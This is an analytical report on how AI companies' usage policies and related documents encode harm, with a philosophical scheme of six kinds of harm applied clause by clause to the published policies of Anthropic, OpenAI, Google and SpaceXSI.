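# Which kinds of harm AI usage policies encode

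## Where AI companies write down what counts as harm

Companies that offer AI models to the public list prohibited uses mainly in a usage policy, which many call an acceptable use policy. The policy is binding, and its prohibitions range from writing malware to forging passports. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) identifies 127 distinct prohibitions in the policies of 30 developers. Developers mostly decide for themselves what to prohibit, except in China, where regulators prescribe part of the list.

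These lists set out what a customer agrees to, and developers also consult them when they choose what to remove from training data, what to train a model to refuse and what to test before release. A usage policy is therefore a fair place to look for what a company counts as harm, whether that is bodily injury, distress, offence, deception, a violated right or damage to society at large. Companies also write this down in other places, for different readers.

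### Four documents and whom they bind

A usage policy binds a model's users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models applies to anyone who submits inputs, including people who type into the app, programmers who build on the model, businesses that reach it through a cloud provider, and those businesses' customers. It forbids all of them to create, buy or sell falsified documents such as fake IDs. Such rules have legal force because developers write them into their terms of service or into the licence for a downloadable model. A model card, the data sheet developers publish with a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but Klyman points out that it is not an enforceable contract.

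A model specification sets out how a model should behave. A usage policy forbids users to plan an assault, for example, while a specification describes what the model should do when someone asks for help with one. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and Klyman calls such documents "model behavior policies". Specifications usually cover more behavior than usage policies. Many developers train their models to be polite but allow users to generate rude text. A specification can't be legally enforced against a model, so the developer has to enforce it through training or through a classifier (a second, smaller model) that filters the first model's output.

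In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets thresholds of dangerous capability and commits itself to precautions once a model crosses them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that scores "High" on a tracked capability needs adequate safeguards, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Most of these frameworks concern catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, though Google has added harmful manipulation to its own. The frameworks are also less common than usage policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on what they make public. All 13 disclosed their prohibited uses, while 7 disclosed any risk thresholds.

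A refusal dataset is a collection of prompts that a model ought to decline, and nobody is obliged to follow it. Each prompt usually has a label, such as "fraud" for a request for a convincing fake payslip. Developers train on some of these datasets and test on others. A dataset with fixed prompts and a fixed scoring method is a safety benchmark, used to compare models. Academic groups write many of the public datasets, so their labels need not match any company's policy.

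### What it means to encode a harm

A company or research group encodes a harm when it names that harm in a written rule or in the label of a test prompt, whether or not it enforces the rule. Anthropic prohibits users from plagiarising, so its policy encodes plagiarism even if the company has never closed an account over it. If a model declines some request every time because of its training, but no rule or label mentions the subject, then nobody has encoded that subject as a harm.

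Anthropic has a catch-all clause that forbids users to break "any other applicable laws", which covers thousands of offences without naming them. Such a clause gives the company grounds to act against almost any crime, but it shows very little about which harms the drafters had in mind, so it does not encode each of those offences.

The definition is narrow because anyone can check whether a harm appears in a policy or a public dataset, but almost nobody outside the companies can check what happens to users who break the rules. A harm can therefore count as encoded even if people get no protection from it.

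### One rule, from policy text to score

The ban on promoting self-harm is a good rule to trace from document to document because it appears at most stages, in a different form each time.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids users to "promote, facilitate, or glamorize suicide or self-harm", and gives as examples soliciting methods, asking for instructions, and asking how to hide the behaviour from others. The wording fits someone who runs a website that encourages self-harm better than it fits a person in crisis, since a suicidal user who asks about methods has, on a literal reading, broken the rule that exists to protect them. The clause also doesn't indicate how the model should reply. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its page of enforcement figures, lists a separate protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

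The company then has to turn a prohibition on users into guidance for a model. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 lists self-harm as one example of "hateful and harmful activities", next to defamation, eating disorders and discrimination. Wan and colleagues cite the passage as a disclosure of permitted and prohibited model behaviour. The prohibition on users covers promoting, instructing and concealing, but the report names only self-harm, which could mean a teenager who wants to talk about it as readily as one who wants a method. Such guidance is also not always public, and Wan and colleagues found no comparable statement from Meta for Llama 4.

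In the next stage, training, developers may filter the text that a model learns from, and they fine-tune the model on example prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Klyman reports that many developers describe the purpose of this method as making outputs that violate the usage policy less likely. The model learns from the examples rather than from the rule itself, so the result depends on what the prompt writers thought of and on how the people comparing responses understood a term such as "self-harm". OpenAI wrote of GPT-4 that it had trained the model to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice". Someone might instead put the question inside a short story or in the slang of an online forum, and only testing can show whether the training carries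 over to such requests.

Outsiders can check little of this. Companies earned an average of 31 percent of the available points for openness about how they acquire data, which includes the instructions they give to the workers who produce it. Eight of the 13 companies published a list of the safety measures they apply after the main phase of training, and only five connected those measures to particular risks. For the companies that did not make this connection, a reader cannot tell which measure, if any, implements the rule on self-harm.

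Someone then tests the model with new prompts and often new labels. IBM gave Wan and colleagues its results for a Granite model on the ATTAQ benchmark under seven headings: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leakage of personal data. Self-harm has no heading of its own, so if the benchmark has prompts about it, their results are counted under a broader heading, perhaps violence or harmful information, and readers can't separate them. A test may also check only how a model handles harmful prompts. A model that refuses every message containing the word "suicide" would do very well on such a test, but it would fail a parent who asks how to talk to a child about suicide. Anthropic built a separate evaluation for Claude 3 to detect when the model treats a harmless prompt as a violation.

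The final product is a numerical score, such as the 0.86 that IBM's model received for both harmful information and violence, on a scale where higher is better. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show how the scorer (the judge model and instructions that turn responses into scores) rated a particular answer about self-harm. In 2025, only four of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the work.

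### Harms that no user commits

A list of what users must not do tends to leave out what the company does. Each section of Anthropic's universal prohibitions opens with "This includes using our products or services to", and the penalties are warnings, limits and loss of access. Neither the wording nor the penalties make sense when applied to the provider.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A contractor who had asked for a pathogen recipe would have broken the company's usage policy, which has a long section on weapons. Leaving the filters off did not break the policy, because documents of this type don't cover the company's own conduct. Anthropic reported the lapse in a risk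 report, which belongs with its commitments about that conduct. Usage policies leave out the environmental impact of training a model for the same reason, and ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the key information about it.

AI companies write usage policies partly to limit their liability. In a shorter post with the same title as the paper, Klyman describes developers as shielding themselves from legal responsibility for misuse. A contract drafted for that purpose will focus on what the other party might do wrong.

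Usage policies leave out harm from ordinary, permitted use for a different reason. They forbid things users do, and in these cases the user has done nothing wrong. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot for five hours a day and gradually stop seeing friends. Every message may be innocent, and any damage comes from all of them together. Or a user might ask a sensible question about a medicine and get a dangerous answer. Anthropic's policy offers an email address and a thumbs-down button for outputs that seem inaccurate, biased or harmful.

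The omission has exceptions. Anthropic permits customers to use Claude in decisions about credit, housing, employment or medical treatment, but in most cases requires that a qualified person review the recommendation and that the person affected be told AI was involved. This rule about permitted use is meant to prevent harm to people who never used the product, though the duty still falls on the customer. In one passage on children's safety, Anthropic itself commits to reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities.

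The rules for a particular customer may also differ from the published text. Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Klyman noted in 2024 that, more generally, a firm in a restricted industry can negotiate a private contract while regulators and the public continue to assume that the public policy applies.

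### Enforcement, and how little companies disclose about it

Companies enforce their policies mainly by monitoring users and restricting their accounts. Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs detection systems and may warn users or slow, limit or end their access. Separate filters block some outputs, though Anthropic says a block does not necessarily mean the user broke a rule. OpenAI relies on automated systems and human reviewers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. These methods work only if the company runs the service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, prohibits various uses in the terms of its chat service. But it also released the weights of its R1 model for download under a licence that prohibits no uses, and people who run R1 on their own computers have no account for DeepSeek to restrict.

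Usage policies face few legal requirements. Klyman found that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but not to enforce those policies. Chinese rules go further and require providers to act against illegal use.

Companies disclose little, and the Index grades their disclosures generously. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, one of the scorecards behind the Index, gives DeepSeek the point for explaining its enforcement process based on one sentence in a user agreement. In that sentence, the company reserves the right to issue warnings, suspend services, ban accounts and report users to the authorities, but it doesn't explain how it finds violations. DeepSeek got no point for enforcement statistics because it published none. Only Anthropic earned all five acceptable-use points, including the one for statistics.

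OpenAI disclosed less about how it enforces its usage rules in 2025 than in 2024. For the 2024 edition, it described a mix of reviewers and classifiers, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found little more in the document accompanying its o3 model than a remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator. OpenAI was probably still enforcing its rules, given what it has told the press. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* also records no disclosed procedure for reporting incidents of misuse.

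Even the best figures do not break bans down by rule. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same six months, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. That 11.4 million combines breaches of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, so the increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or a campaign against accounts in those countries. The total does not show how many bans involved self-harm. It falls well short of the sample answer that Stanford's graders wrote for this question, which was a quarterly report with violations counted by category.

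Child sexual abuse is the only harm with a usable count, and US law requires companies to report it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the same period.

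## How to sort a rule by the kind of harm it prevents

Each company groups its prohibitions under its own headings, so the headings are poor categories for comparing policies. In Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), the ban on helping with self-harm comes under "dangerous or illegal activities", while the ban on violence shares a heading with hate speech and pornography. To find out how much of the policy concerns bodily injury, a reader has to re-sort the rules by the kind of harm they prevent. That requires a definition of harm, and philosophers of law have proposed several.

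### What harm means

The best-known account of harm comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who asked which conduct the criminal law may punish. His account starts from the idea of an interest. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains that a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Almost everyone has an interest in health and enough money, because people need them whatever else they want from life. Finishing a book can also be an interest if it is the writer's settled aim. A passing wish does not count. Football fans with no bet on a match may long for their team to win, but few have a stake in the result.

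Feinberg (1984) defines harm as a setback to someone's interest that also wrongs them, and Cohen (2018) defends a version of this definition in *Harm*. If a branch from a man's own tree falls on his head, he suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged him. Feinberg imagined a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. The fall would leave them worse off, but the sneezer would have done nothing wrong, so it would not be a harm in Feinberg's sense.

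Deciding what counts as a wrong takes moral judgment, and people will disagree about it. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Cohen quotes, calls the existing definitions of harm a "mess" and would replace the concept. Cohen answers that some cases are beyond dispute and that people can reason from them to the doubtful ones. Someone sorting a usage policy can do much the same by deciding in advance where the doubtful clauses go.

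Feinberg's definition is still too narrow for usage policies. His principle for the criminal law concerns "harm to persons other than the actor", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* words it. Google bans help with self-harm even though a user who looks for ways to hurt themselves may wrong nobody else.

On the counterfactual account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Applying the test means comparing how well the person fares in the real world with how well they fare in the most similar world where the event does not happen. The account does not require wrongdoing, so an earthquake or a justified act of self-defence can harm someone.

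The account has trouble with harms that would have happened anyway. In an example of Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack he would have died a moment later, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley and several other philosophers find this implication unacceptable.

Hanna replies that an event can harm someone in one respect without harming them overall. Life-saving surgery harms a patient by being invasive but benefits them overall. The heart attack harms Batman in some respects, because it hurts and because it and the cannonball together cost him the rest of his life, but it probably leaves him no worse off overall. Bradley gives a harder case in which a furious man chokes a philosopher and would have dismembered him if the man hadn't taken anger management. By the counterfactual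 test, the choking is a benefit. Hanna agrees that this can't be right if the man was free to hold back, and changes the comparison for free acts. The philosopher is worse off than he would have been if the man had not tried to hurt him at all.

The same difficulty arises with chatbots. If a poisoner gets a recipe from a chatbot but could have found it in a library, the chatbot has not made the victim worse off. The sensible comparison for sorting rules, which is close to Hanna's revised one, is with a world where nobody poisons anybody, with or without a chatbot. The victim is worse off than in that world, so a ban on poison recipes is a rule against physical injury, regardless of how much poisoning it prevents.

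Neither account covers a wrong that does no damage. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* (Healey, 2017) discusses a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as it was. He has wronged you, though you are no worse off. Healey suggests that the link between interests and wrongs may be indirect. Because people have interests in privacy and in running their own lives, they can reasonably insist on a general rule against such visits, and someone who breaks the rule wrongs them even when the visit does no harm. A stalker who tracks a stranger's phone and never uses the data wrongs the stranger in the same way. Sorting a rule therefore means asking which interest it protects in general, because some breaches do no damage.

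Feinberg treated offence separately from harm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) reprints his description of offence as a mix of disliked but painless mental states, including disgust, embarrassment and boredom. He thought the law could sometimes prohibit serious offence, with lighter penalties than for harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, he considered how intense the offence is, how many people feel it and, above all, how easily they can avoid it. For example, readers who find a novel disgusting can easily avoid the offence by closing the book.

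To sort a clause by harm, a sorter needs to know only who the victim is and what the victim loses. Legal moralists would object to sorting by harm because they hold that the immorality of an act is itself a reason to prohibit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one of them, Michael Moore, argues that people care about harm to others because causing it breaches a moral obligation. If Moore is right, a ban on fraud is fundamentally a ban on a wrong. He and Feinberg could still agree on who the victim of a fraud is and what the victim loses, so a sorter could place the clause without settling their disagreement.

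### Six kinds that are not of one type

No single account of harm supplies categories for everything that companies prohibit, so the six kinds draw on all of them.

| Kind of harm | A clause belongs here if its purpose is to prevent | What marks the kind |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | death, wounds or illness | an effect on the body |
| Distress | fear, humiliation or other mental suffering that someone's conduct inflicts on a person | an effect on the mind |
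| Offence | disgust, shock or resentment at content, whether or not the content targets the person who feels it | a reaction |
| Deception | false beliefs that someone sets out to create | a method |
| Violation of rights | use of a person's body, image, data, work or legal position without the consent or safeguards that others owe them | a wrong, with or without damage |
| Societal harm | damage to an institution or a whole population, beyond the losses of particular victims | scale |

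The definitions overlap because they pick out different sorts of thing. Someone who posts a fake notice that polling day has moved deceives the people who read it, keeps some of them from voting and, if enough people believe it, spoils the election. Deception in particular often leads to other harms. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) note in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of risks from AI, that people who make decisions based on false beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm.

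Deception has its own category because drafters often define the prohibited act by the lie. Four of Google's five clauses on misleading conduct end with the words "in order to deceive", and one of them covers passing off a chatbot's text as purely human work, which may cause the reader no loss. Sorting by effects alone would be tidier, with a fake cancer cure under injury and a fake investment under loss of money, but it would leave no place for that clause.

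The mixed scheme has a gap too, since it has no separate kind for loss of money or property. Feinberg lists financial sufficiency next to health among the interests that everyone has. Under the six kinds, a financial loss counts as deception when a swindler causes it by lying, and as a violation of rights when someone takes or copies another person's property. A reader who cares mostly about economic harm will have to look under both kinds.

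Distress can also be hard to tell from offence, because the feelings can be equally strong. Simpson, in *Prevent harm, allow offence?*, distinguishes them by cause. A believer who comes across mockery of their religion is upset because of their beliefs, and the mockery need not be about them. Someone who receives threats every evening would be upset whatever they believed, because of what another person is doing to them. Simpson admits that some cases fall in between, such as repeated mockery intended to humiliate.

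### The procedure and its defaults

The procedure takes one clause at a time:

1. Take each lowest-level clause in the policy and count it once, however many things it lists. Skip headings and exceptions, which prohibit nothing by themselves.
2. Ask who would be worse off if people did what the clause forbids, and in which interest. Answer for the typical case.
3. Assign one primary kind. If an honest version of the act would be acceptable, the primary kind is deception, whatever losses follow from the lie. Use societal harm only where the clause is about an institution or a population and no narrower kind fits. Add a secondary kind if the clause plainly guards against something else as well, but leave it out of the totals.
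4. Send a clause to the remainder if what it protects is a computer system, the law as such or the provider.

Some subjects come up in nearly every policy and could reasonably fit more than one category. Giving each of them a fixed default category keeps the sorting consistent across companies.

Rules on suicide and self-harm go under physical injury. Distress usually comes before the injury, but the rules cover methods and encouragement to protect the person's life and body.

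Child sexual abuse and non-consensual intimate imagery go under rights because they violate the victim's rights whether or not they also cause injury or lasting distress. A woman whose colleague generates a nude picture of her has a complaint against him even if she never finds out. Sexual abuse always violates a child's rights because a child cannot give valid consent. There is also a good case for classifying child abuse by the injury and distress it can cause.

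Under Simpson's test, harassment counts as distress because the harasser picks a target, and the target's suffering depends little on the target's own convictions.

Adult sexual content and hate speech go under offence, where Feinberg discussed both. Placing hate speech there is the most disputable default, because some philosophers regard such speech as an attack on equal citizenship.

High-stakes decisions, such as those about credit or housing, are sorted under rights because of what Cohen calls the baseline problem. Judging whether something set back an interest requires knowing where the interest stood before. If a family's application for a flat fails because of a faulty program, the family still has the home it had yesterday, so by that baseline it has lost nothing. It is worse off only compared with the fair decision it should have had, and a claim to a fair decision is a right.

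### Google's twenty clauses

Google's policy is short enough to sort in full. Google last modified it on 17 December 2024, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives platform policies, still recorded that date in October 2026. The policy's four headings contain eight, three, four and five lowest-level clauses, for a total of 20. The clauses below are numbered in Google's order, with shortened wording.

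| Clause | Who is worse off, and how | Primary kind | Secondary kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Child sexual abuse or exploitation | Children, in their bodily and sexual integrity | Rights | Physical injury |
| 1.2 Violent extremism or terrorism | People whom attackers kill or wound | Physical injury | Societal harm |
| 1.3 Non-consensual intimate imagery | The person shown, in control over their own image | Rights | Distress |
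| 1.4 Self-harm | The person who self-harms, in life and health | Physical injury | – |
| 1.5 Illegal activities, such as making regulated substances | Varies with the law in question | Remainder | Physical injury |
| 1.6 Violating others' rights, including privacy and intellectual property | The owner of the data or the work | Rights | – |
| 1.7 Tracking or monitoring people without consent | The person under watch, in privacy | Rights | – |
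| 1.8 Harmful automated decisions in high-risk domains without human supervision | Applicants, patients or tenants, in fair treatment | Rights | – |
| 2.1 Spam, phishing or malware | Owners and users of computer systems | Remainder | Deception |
| 2.2 Abuse of or interference with infrastructure or services | Google and other operators | Remainder | – |
| 2.3 Getting round abuse protections or safety filters | Google, in the working of its safeguards | Remainder | – |
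| 3.1 Hatred or hate speech | Members of the group under attack, and others who see it | Offence | Rights |
| 3.2 Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse or insults | The target, in peace of mind | Distress | – |
| 3.3 Violence or incitement to violence | The victims of the violence | Physical injury | – |
| 3.4 Sexually explicit content | People who dislike seeing it | Offence | – |
| 4.1 Frauds, scams or other deceptive actions | People who believe the lie, usually in money | Deception | – |
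| 4.2 Impersonating someone in order to deceive | The audience, and the person impersonated | Deception | Rights |
| 4.3 Misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas | People who rely on false experts | Deception | Physical injury |
| 4.4 Misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices | Voters and patients | Deception | Societal harm |
| 4.5 Claiming that only a human made the content | Readers and viewers | Deception | – |

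Deception and rights account for five clauses each, which together make up half the policy. Of the other clauses, four fall in the remainder category, three concern physical injury, two concern offence and one concerns distress. No clause has societal harm as its primary kind, although it appears twice as a secondary one.

Moving hate speech from offence to rights makes rights the single largest category, with six clauses, and leaves sexually explicit content as the only clause under offence. Each clause in a policy this size accounts for five percentage points, so one such decision can change the ranking.

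At least five other clauses are open to argument. Clause 1.1 could go under physical injury if the sorter looks at what abusers do to children rather than at consent. Clause 1.2 could count as societal harm because terrorists usually want to frighten a population or force a political change. Google's own example in clause 1.5 is instructions for making or obtaining regulated substances, so a sorter who gives weight to it will choose physical injury. Clause 2.1 groups spam and malware with phishing, which is deceptive by definition. Clause 4.4 mentions elections alongside quack medicine, so a sorter who cares more about the election than the method could choose societal harm.

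The last column of the next table gives the lowest and highest possible totals for each kind of harm if all six disputed clauses, including hate speech, can move in those ways.

| Kind of harm | With the defaults | With hate speech under rights | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 3 | 3 | 2–5 |
| Distress | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offence | 2 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Deception | 5 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Violation of rights | 5 | 6 | 4–6 |
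| Societal harm | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Remainder | 4 | 4 | 2–4 |

The order of the most common kinds of harm is therefore uncertain. Even physical injury could come first, but only if several disputed clauses were all decided in its favour. The bottom of the ranking is more reliable, since distress stays at one clause and offence and societal harm each have at most two.

A clause count also depends on how the drafters divide the text. Google bans all violence and incitement to violence in one clause and claiming a chatbot's work as one's own in another, which doesn't imply that it thinks the two equally bad. When Google published the current version, it explained in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it had simplified the language and regrouped the prohibited behaviours without introducing any new policies. It had also made some bans explicit, including the one on non-consensual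 intimate imagery. A rewrite like that can change the count for a kind of harm even when the company prohibits exactly what it did before. The count is therefore a fair measure of what drafters chose to spell out, but it doesn't reliably show how seriously they take each harm.

Google's closing sentence allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. It applies to all 20 clauses but isn't one itself, so it adds nothing to the totals. Google could still permit a documentary about a massacre, for example, even if it contains violence, hatred and things that many viewers find offensive. Hanna's distinction between harm in one respect and harm overall is useful here, although Hanna weighs good and bad for the same person, while Google would weigh harm to some people against benefits to the public.

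### How the six kinds compare with two established taxonomies

Researchers have made many other lists of AI risks, mostly for purposes broader than usage policies. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021), an early and influential example, also has six categories, but it divides the subject differently. One category covers users or product developers who try to cause harm with a language model, and nearly all of Google's clauses would fit in it. Another covers unfairness and toxicity, including the harm disadvantaged groups suffer when a model works less well for them, which no user causes.

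Slattery and colleagues revised the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues until it fit the risks they had collected. The March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its subdomain for exposure to toxic content includes hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts, child sexual abuse material and pornography. The scheme used here puts Google's clauses on those subjects under offence, physical injury, rights and the remainder. Toxic content is a sensible category for filtering text, but it is less useful for finding out whom a rule protects, since the child in an abuse image and an adult who dislikes pornography have very different things at stake.

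On deception, however, Slattery and colleagues draw more distinctions than the six kinds do. They separate false information that an AI system produces inadvertently from disinformation campaigns, and put fraud in a third subdomain with plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery. The six kinds group all intentional deceit together, place the imagery under rights, and don't cover inadvertent errors by AI systems.

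The repository is also much broader. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42 percent of its risks to AI systems and 38 percent to human decisions. A usage policy can address only the latter. More than three-quarters of the frameworks they reviewed discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes unemployment, concentrated power and data centres' energy use. None of Google's 20 clauses is mainly about any of these.

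Sorting by interest can group together harms that the repository separates. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and they keep the two in separate subdomains. Under the six kinds, both are violations of rights, so they are counted together.

No test has shown that independent readers using either scheme would sort the same items the same way. Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to several domains, could not place 13 percent of their collection in any, and acknowledge that they have not checked for agreement among coders outside their team. For the six kinds, the nearest substitute for such a test is to publish where each clause was placed, as in the table of Google's policy, so that readers who disagree with a placement can change it and recount the totals.

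## How the clauses of published policies divide

In Google's policy, deception and violations of rights are the most common harms, with five clauses each. The policy has only 20 clauses, too few to show whether that pattern is typical, but three other providers have longer ones. Anthropic's policy, effective 12 November 2026, has 88 clauses in its universal standards, which apply to every user. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, contain 33. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August, contains 32 and covers the chatbot Grok. SpaceXSI was called xAI before a rebranding that Gizmodo reported earlier in 2026, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) give its full name as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

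### The count

The figures below are this report's own count. Each clause appears once, under its primary kind of harm, and each percentage is a share of one provider's clauses. Anthropic wrote just over half of the 173 clauses, so the last column averages the four providers' percentages instead of pooling their clauses.

| Kind of harm (own count) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI | Average share |
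|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | 12 (14%) | 5 (15%) | 3 (15%) | 4 (13%) | 14% |
| Distress | 4 (5%) | 3 (9%) | 1 (5%) | 0 | 5% |
| Offence | 5 (6%) | 0 | 2 (10%) | 0 | 4% |
| Deception | 19 (22%) | 2 (6%) | 5 (25%) | 6 (19%) | 18% |
| Violation of rights | 22 (25%) | 14 (42%) | 5 (25%) | 9 (28%) | 30% |
| Societal harm | 6 (7%) | 2 (6%) | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Remainder | 20 (23%) | 7 (21%) | 4 (20%) | 13 (41%) | 26% |
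| All clauses | 88 | 33 | 20 | 32 | |

Of the six kinds of harm, rights take up the largest share of every policy, though they tie with deception in Google's. Rights and deception together make up nearly half of the average policy. Distress, offence and societal harm never exceed a tenth of any policy, and SpaceXSI's has no clause that is mainly about any of them. A quarter of the average policy falls outside the six kinds and consists mostly of rules that protect computer systems or the provider.

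More clauses concern rights than physical injury, largely because child sexual abuse counts by default as a violation of rights. Of the 173 clauses, 13 concern the abuse or sexualisation of children, and moving them to physical injury would leave the two kinds level at 37 clauses each. The low figure for societal harm is also partly due to the procedure, which uses that kind only when no narrower one fits. Nine of Anthropic's clauses, on covert influence campaigns and political lies, count as deception. If they counted as societal harm, Anthropic's total for that kind would rise from six to 15, or 17 percent of its clauses.

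Nested lists are another source of disagreement. OpenAI's clause on automating high-stakes actions lists 12 areas, such as housing and migration, and its ban on training rival models lists three examples. Because these items only spell out the bans, each ban counts as one clause. A sorter who also counted the 15 items would get 48 clauses for OpenAI, more than half of them under rights.

The count excludes Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses because they set conditions on permitted uses. These rules cover 11 areas of advice and decisions and six kinds of physical action by machines, such as steering a vehicle where people may be present. Including them all would raise the share of Anthropic's clauses that concern rights to 31 percent and the share that concern physical injury to 17 percent. SpaceXSI states two of its prohibitions twice in almost the same words. The count includes both copies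 because its purpose is to measure text.

### Where the clauses went

Anthropic's headings are more specific than Google's, and only six of the 15 hold clauses of more than one kind.

| Anthropic's heading, shortened | Clauses | Primary kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 4 | Rights 2, physical injury 1, remainder 1 |
| Critical infrastructure | 3 | Societal harm 3 |
| Computer or network systems | 8 | Remainder 8 |
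| Weapons | 6 | Physical injury 6 |
| Violence and hateful behaviour | 4 | Physical injury 3, rights 1 |
| Privacy and identity | 3 | Rights 3 |
| Children's safety | 6 | Rights 6 |
| Cruel or psychologically harmful conduct | 9 | Distress 4, physical injury 2, offence 1, rights 1, remainder 1 |
| Disinformation | 4 | Deception 4 |
| Deceptive campaigns | 6 | Deception 6 |
| Democratic processes | 5 | Deception 3, societal harm 2 |
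| Surveillance, censorship and law enforcement | 9 | Rights 8, societal harm 1 |
| Fraudulent or predatory practices | 9 | Deception 6, remainder 2, rights 1 |
| Platform abuse | 8 | Remainder 8 |
| Sexually explicit content | 4 | Offence 4 |

The heading on cruel conduct is the most mixed. It includes suicide and eating disorders (physical injury), non-consensual intimate imagery (rights) and the glorification of gore (offence). One clause forbids products that use deceptive techniques to cause emotional harm. It counts as distress because causing such harm openly would be no more acceptable. Another clause forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models, and it goes in the remainder because the six kinds describe harm to people.

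Trade in counterfeit or illicitly acquired goods counts under rights because someone copies or takes another person's property. Plagiarism counts under deception because the same text would be fine with proper attribution. Anthropic's ban on efforts to suppress turnout through "deception or intimidation" counts under societal harm because neither method defines the act. Helping a government censor also counts under societal harm because it affects what a whole population can read.

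Of OpenAI's 14 rights clauses, six cover privacy, five cover the abuse of minors or sexual and violent roleplay involving them, and one each covers intimate imagery, high-stakes automation and unlicensed professional advice. The clause on unlicensed advice fits better under rights than in the remainder, because a client or patient loses the safeguard of a qualified person's judgment. It could go to the remainder if its purpose were to uphold licensing law. Anthropic treats such advice like high-stakes decisions and requires human review for both.

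The rest of OpenAI's list is easier to place. Physical injury covers self-harm, violence, weapons, and two rules against encouraging minors to diet unhealthily or attempt dangerous challenges. Distress covers harassment, shaming minors about their bodies, and exposing them to age-inappropriate content, though the exposure rule could also go under offence. Deception has two clauses, on academic dishonesty and fraud, and societal harm has two, on political interference and unapproved national security work. The remainder covers gambling, illicit goods, attacks on systems, and four rules that protect OpenAI's models.

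SpaceXSI's nine rights clauses include rules on copyright, sexualised images of real people, child exploitation, stalking and the destruction of property. Its six deception clauses range from forging documents to removing watermarks from AI output. The policy lists watermark removal among acts that damage the service, but it is viewers who are harmed when they mistake the output for something else. Four clauses concern physical injury, including one on animal cruelty, and the other 13 fall in the remainder.

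### The same subject under different rules

The providers differ most in how they cover deception. OpenAI covers "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in a single line. Anthropic uses 19 clauses, with separate ones for concealed sponsorship, networks of fake news outlets, and websites set up to mislead search engines or chatbots. Both companies forbid fake grassroots campaigns, but Anthropic's policy lists the specific methods.

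OpenAI is stricter on politics. Its single line on the subject prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic prohibits political uses that deceive, intimidate or disrupt. As the policies are worded, a candidate's staff could use Claude, but not ChatGPT, to draft an honest leaflet. Anthropic is stricter on law enforcement. It forbids any use of its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, whereas OpenAI allows uses that it has reviewed and approved.

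Anthropic and Google prohibit adult sexual content. OpenAI has no clause against consensual adult material, and SpaceXSI restricts only sexual depictions of real people and children. SpaceXSI also warns users that suggestive prompts may produce coarse language, crude humour, sexual situations or violence. It has no general rule against harassment, bullying or hate speech, so a user who asked Grok for insults to send to a classmate would break no specific clause unless the messages amounted to stalking, doxing or defamation.

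Anthropic's policy has six clauses on weapons, while OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's have one each. SpaceXSI's clause names biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons but not guns. Google's policy doesn't mention weapons, so a request for bomb-making instructions would instead break its rules on violence, terrorism or illegal activity.

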